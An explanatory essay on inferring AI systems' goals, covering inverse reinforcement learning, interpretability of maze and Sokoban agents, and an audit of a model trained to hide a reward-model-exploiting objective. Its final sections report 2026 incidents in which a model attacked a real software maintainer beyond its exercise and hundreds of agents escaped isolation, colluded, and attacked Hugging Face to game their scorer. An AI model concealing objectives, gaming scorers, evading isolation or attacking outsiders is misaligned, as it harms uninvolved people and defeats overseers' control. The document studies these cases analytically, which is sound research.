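The first sum is over rewards $R$ that an agent might be pursuing, and the second is over *devices* $d$, which are rules for acting without any goal. Each $\eta$ is the prior probability of that reward or device. The system counts as an agent if the first sum is larger.

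Suppose a player goes right at all ten forks in a level. If we describe the player as a device that follows a fixed sequence of lefts and rights, and treat all 1,024 sequences as equally likely, this one has a probability of about 0.001. Suppose instead that the player has one of four equally likely goals and acts on it at 90% of forks. The goal of going right then gives the sequence a probability of $\tfrac14\times0.9^{10}$, or about 0.087, nearly 90 times as much. But if we had thought there was a 10% chance of a device that always goes right, the device description would give the sequence a higher probability. The definition makes Dennett's idea precise, and it shows that the verdict depends on which goalless rules we thought plausible beforehand. For the simple program, the rule "press right" is all we need. The trained agent has to get past obstacles it has never seen, so it helps to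 know which way it is heading.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that the answer is rarely unique. An agent that walks straight to the end of a corridor is behaving perfectly if the end is worth 10, if it is worth 1,000, or if every step before the end carries a penalty of 1. The same is true if every reward is zero, because then no action is better than any other. Ng and Russell suggested preferring a reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, which at least rules out a reward of zero everywhere.

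Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change which outcomes an agent prefers. If the agent is perfectly rational, observers can remove much of the rest by watching it in enough different environments. Researchers changed the environment in this way when they moved the coin.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that observing an agent in more environments can't remove. The paper is about how an AI system might infer what people want, but the argument also applies to networks. The paper divides an agent into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi$, the rule for what to do in each situation. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. We observe only the policy, and several pairs of planner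 and reward produce the policy of running past the coin.

| What the agent values | How it plans |
|---|---|
| The right-hand end | competently |
| The coin | competently if the coin is by the wall, otherwise as if it were there |
| Being far from the right-hand end | by always choosing the worst action for its own reward |
| Nothing | by going right whatever it values |

All four make the same predictions in every level anyone could build. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so a perfect behavioural clone would not help identify the reward.

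We might hope to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that this doesn't work either. The pair with no values at all is about as simple as the policy itself, since its planner just is the policy. And for any sensible pair there is another of similar length with the opposite reward. If we define the planner $-p$ as doing with each reward what $p$ would do with its negative, then

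$$-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

and the description needs only two extra minus signs. A helper that chose the wrong pair could do great damage while trying to give the agent what it wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions that observation alone can't supply. Some of these assumptions are easy to defend for a trained network. Training rewarded the CoinRun agents for getting coins and changed whatever got in the way, so it would be strange if it had produced a planner that always chose the worst action. This argument doesn't help us choose between the first two rows of the table, because both kinds of agent would have done equally well in training. But they differ in whether they register where the coin is, and we might be able to find that out by looking inside the network.

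### Utility functions fitted to a language model's answers

A language model has no coin to run past, but researchers can ask what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a life. They then looked for a *utility function*, a score for each outcome, that would reproduce the choices. The method gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

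$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the difference into a probability. If the average utilities are 1 and 0, and both variances are a half, the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time.

More capable models gave answers that fitted a utility function better. *Utility Engineering* presents this as evidence that models develop coherent value systems, and warns that adjusting their outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them.

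The fitted function is a surrogate model of the answers, and a close fit shows that the answers are consistent but not why. A program that scored each outcome by how pleasant its wording sounded, and always chose the higher score, would choose consistently. A utility function would fit its choices perfectly, even though the program would have preferences only about wording.

The format of the questions can also mislead. If a model always chooses the first option, and researchers ask each question in both orders and average the results, every pair comes out at 50%. The fitted function then represents the model as indifferent between all outcomes, which is accurate about the outcomes but hides the model's strong habit of choosing whatever comes first. Forcing a choice between two options can also make a slight leaning look like a preference that the model would not express if it could answer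 "neither".

The most serious objection is that the surrogate is fitted to a model's answers about hypothetical outcomes, while people mostly want to know what the model will do. *Utility Engineering* asks whether models merely parrot opinions or have values that shape their decisions. Consistent answers make parroting less likely if parroting means repeating a jumble of other people's views. To show that the values shape decisions, researchers would have to predict a model's actions from its fitted utilities. On Dennett's view, success across a wide enough range of actions would be sufficient proof, but Fodor would still want to know whether the utilities correspond to anything that influences the choice.

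### Cheese, boxes and internal plans

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked inside one of these networks, which had been trained with the cheese in various places near that corner. They found eleven *channels* (grids of activations laid out like the maze) that tracked where the cheese was.

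To check whether the network used this information, they raised an activation at a chosen point in one of these channels without changing the picture of the maze. The mouse often went to that point, although there was nothing there. This worked better for points near its usual route to the corner than for points far from it.

The experiment supports the claim that the network contains a movable marker for the cheese and that this marker influences where the mouse goes. Watching the mouse could not have supported that claim. The experiment also counts against the idea that the mouse ignored distant cheese only because the network failed to register it, the kind of explanation given in the second row of the CoinRun table. However, the corner still attracted the mouse. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, so neither "reach the cheese"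 nor "reach the corner" is a complete description.

A network that steers towards something may still choose each move without considering later ones. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues tested for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes back, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had no built-in planning procedure.

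Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together the readings formed a route, which the network extended and corrected during its internal computation. Because a probe can find information that a network doesn't use, the researchers also wrote a different route into the activations. The network usually followed the new route, even when it was worse than the original.

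This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. A record of solved puzzles alone would not show this, because well-trained reflexes might solve many of the same puzzles. But the evidence doesn't show what goal the plans serve. If every training puzzle had put the marked squares against the left wall, a network could have learned to plan expertly with the goal of pushing boxes to the left.

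### An audit with a known answer

Researchers rarely know a language model's real goals, so they can't easily tell whether a method for finding them works. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model to have a goal they had chosen. Language models often learn from a *reward model*, a second network that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues wrote documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on these documents, then trained it to exploit most of the flaws and not to reveal this.

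The model also exploited some of the flaws that it had only read about and never practised exploiting. Like moving the coin, this helps distinguish between two explanations. A collection of separate habits would account for the chocolate but not for these exploits, while a goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly predicts both.

Four teams that didn't know the objective then had three days to find it. Three of them had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The experiment was small, and we can't tell from it how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams also had the data. But it does show that investigators with enough access can sometimes find a concealed objective. The AI auditor that used natural language autoencoders on a similar problem succeeded much less often.

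The auditors could compare their conclusion with what the trainers had done. When a model develops a goal that nobody chose, investigators have nothing to compare theirs with, so they have to rule out other explanations instead.

### A replay in which the target is real

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer who had no connection to the exercise. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas" belonging to the exercise. Perhaps it meant no harm to anyone real and mistook real people for part of the exercise, or perhaps it would have done whatever seemed likely to complete the task. Both explanations fit what the model did because, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe, different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour.

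In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them by replaying the incident in a simulator without internet access. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue. They ran the replay 25 times for each of nine amounts of added information. Separately, they asked the model about the same situation.

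With about four statements added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it didn't attack less often. With all 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The result rules out the most innocent explanation, that the model would have stopped if it had known the facts. The model could probably also work out what the facts implied, since it did so when asked. The explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, so the model was able to change course.

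Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of *motivated reasoning*, in which the conclusion that suits the task influences how the model treats the evidence. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, which many real programmers do. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

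One-sided errors could have another cause. Most cybersecurity exercises are simulated, and a model that had learned to expect this would also make mistakes in one direction. This expectation doesn't explain as well why the same model, given the same summary, could say that the attack would harm a real person. But the two causes may be hard to separate. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each step of the replay, it became more likely over time to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

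The replay is also a stand-in, and it differs from the original incident in important ways. The maintainer in the replay was simulated, and a model that noticed this might reasonably ignore statements that the maintainer was real. The researchers left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of their main comparison because it so often showed signs of noticing. They think this problem had little effect on Mythos 5. In a separate set of simulated exercises, fewer than 10% of Mythos 5's runs included a statement in its reasoning that the results were fabricated.

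The replay began when the model was about to act, so we can learn from it about continuing an attack but not about starting one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original runs. Anyone who claims that it will do anything to complete a task has to explain why it took no such actions in the other 34.

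The separate exercises show why motives matter even when behaviour is the same. Across 100 scenarios, each run several times, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever carried out the final stage of an attack on an outsider. When GPT-5.5 held back, the reasons in its reasoning were mainly practical obstacles, while those in Opus 5.5's were mainly that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. If these reasons are accurate, removing the obstacles would make GPT-5.5 more dangerous but change Opus 5.5 little. But newer Anthropic models were much more likely to recognise the exercises as tests of their conduct, so Opus 5.5 might behave worse when it doesn't think anyone is checking.

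### Motives read from transcripts

In another incident that month, about 1,200 AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research.

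They used AI to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their work, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
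| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning about the scorer, and about 30% by finding solutions or records.

Whatever the agents wrote in their reasoning, their situation is evidence against the obvious explanation of the attack, which is that they mainly wanted to steal the answers. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to generate the answer to any of their tasks. They expected the scorer to reject improperly obtained answers, so information about the scorer was more useful to them than another copy of the answers. One agent that had organised much of the cheating also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after finding no connection to the systems that ran its task.

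The transcripts also suggest that the agents did not misunderstand what the test allowed. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found no case in which one concluded that cheating was intended. This case therefore lacks the mistaken belief that might have excused Mythos 5.

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to get information for others, and wrote that this would help their "peers", so concern for their own scores doesn't explain everything either. But we can't conclude that they valued one another's success. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been treating messages from other agents as instructions. The investigators did not look into this.

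The table may be inaccurate because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. They noticed that the model often adopted an agent's point of view uncritically. The agents' written reasoning may also leave out what influenced a decision, but it is better evidence here than it would be if they had been defending themselves to an investigator, because they seldom showed any concern about hiding from people.

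Above all, the investigators could not run the main model themselves, so they had no equivalent of AISI's replay. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. With that access, the investigators could have told new agents exactly how the scorer works before giving them the chance to join the attack. Far fewer should join if the original agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, but about as many should join if the original agents were following other agents' instructions.
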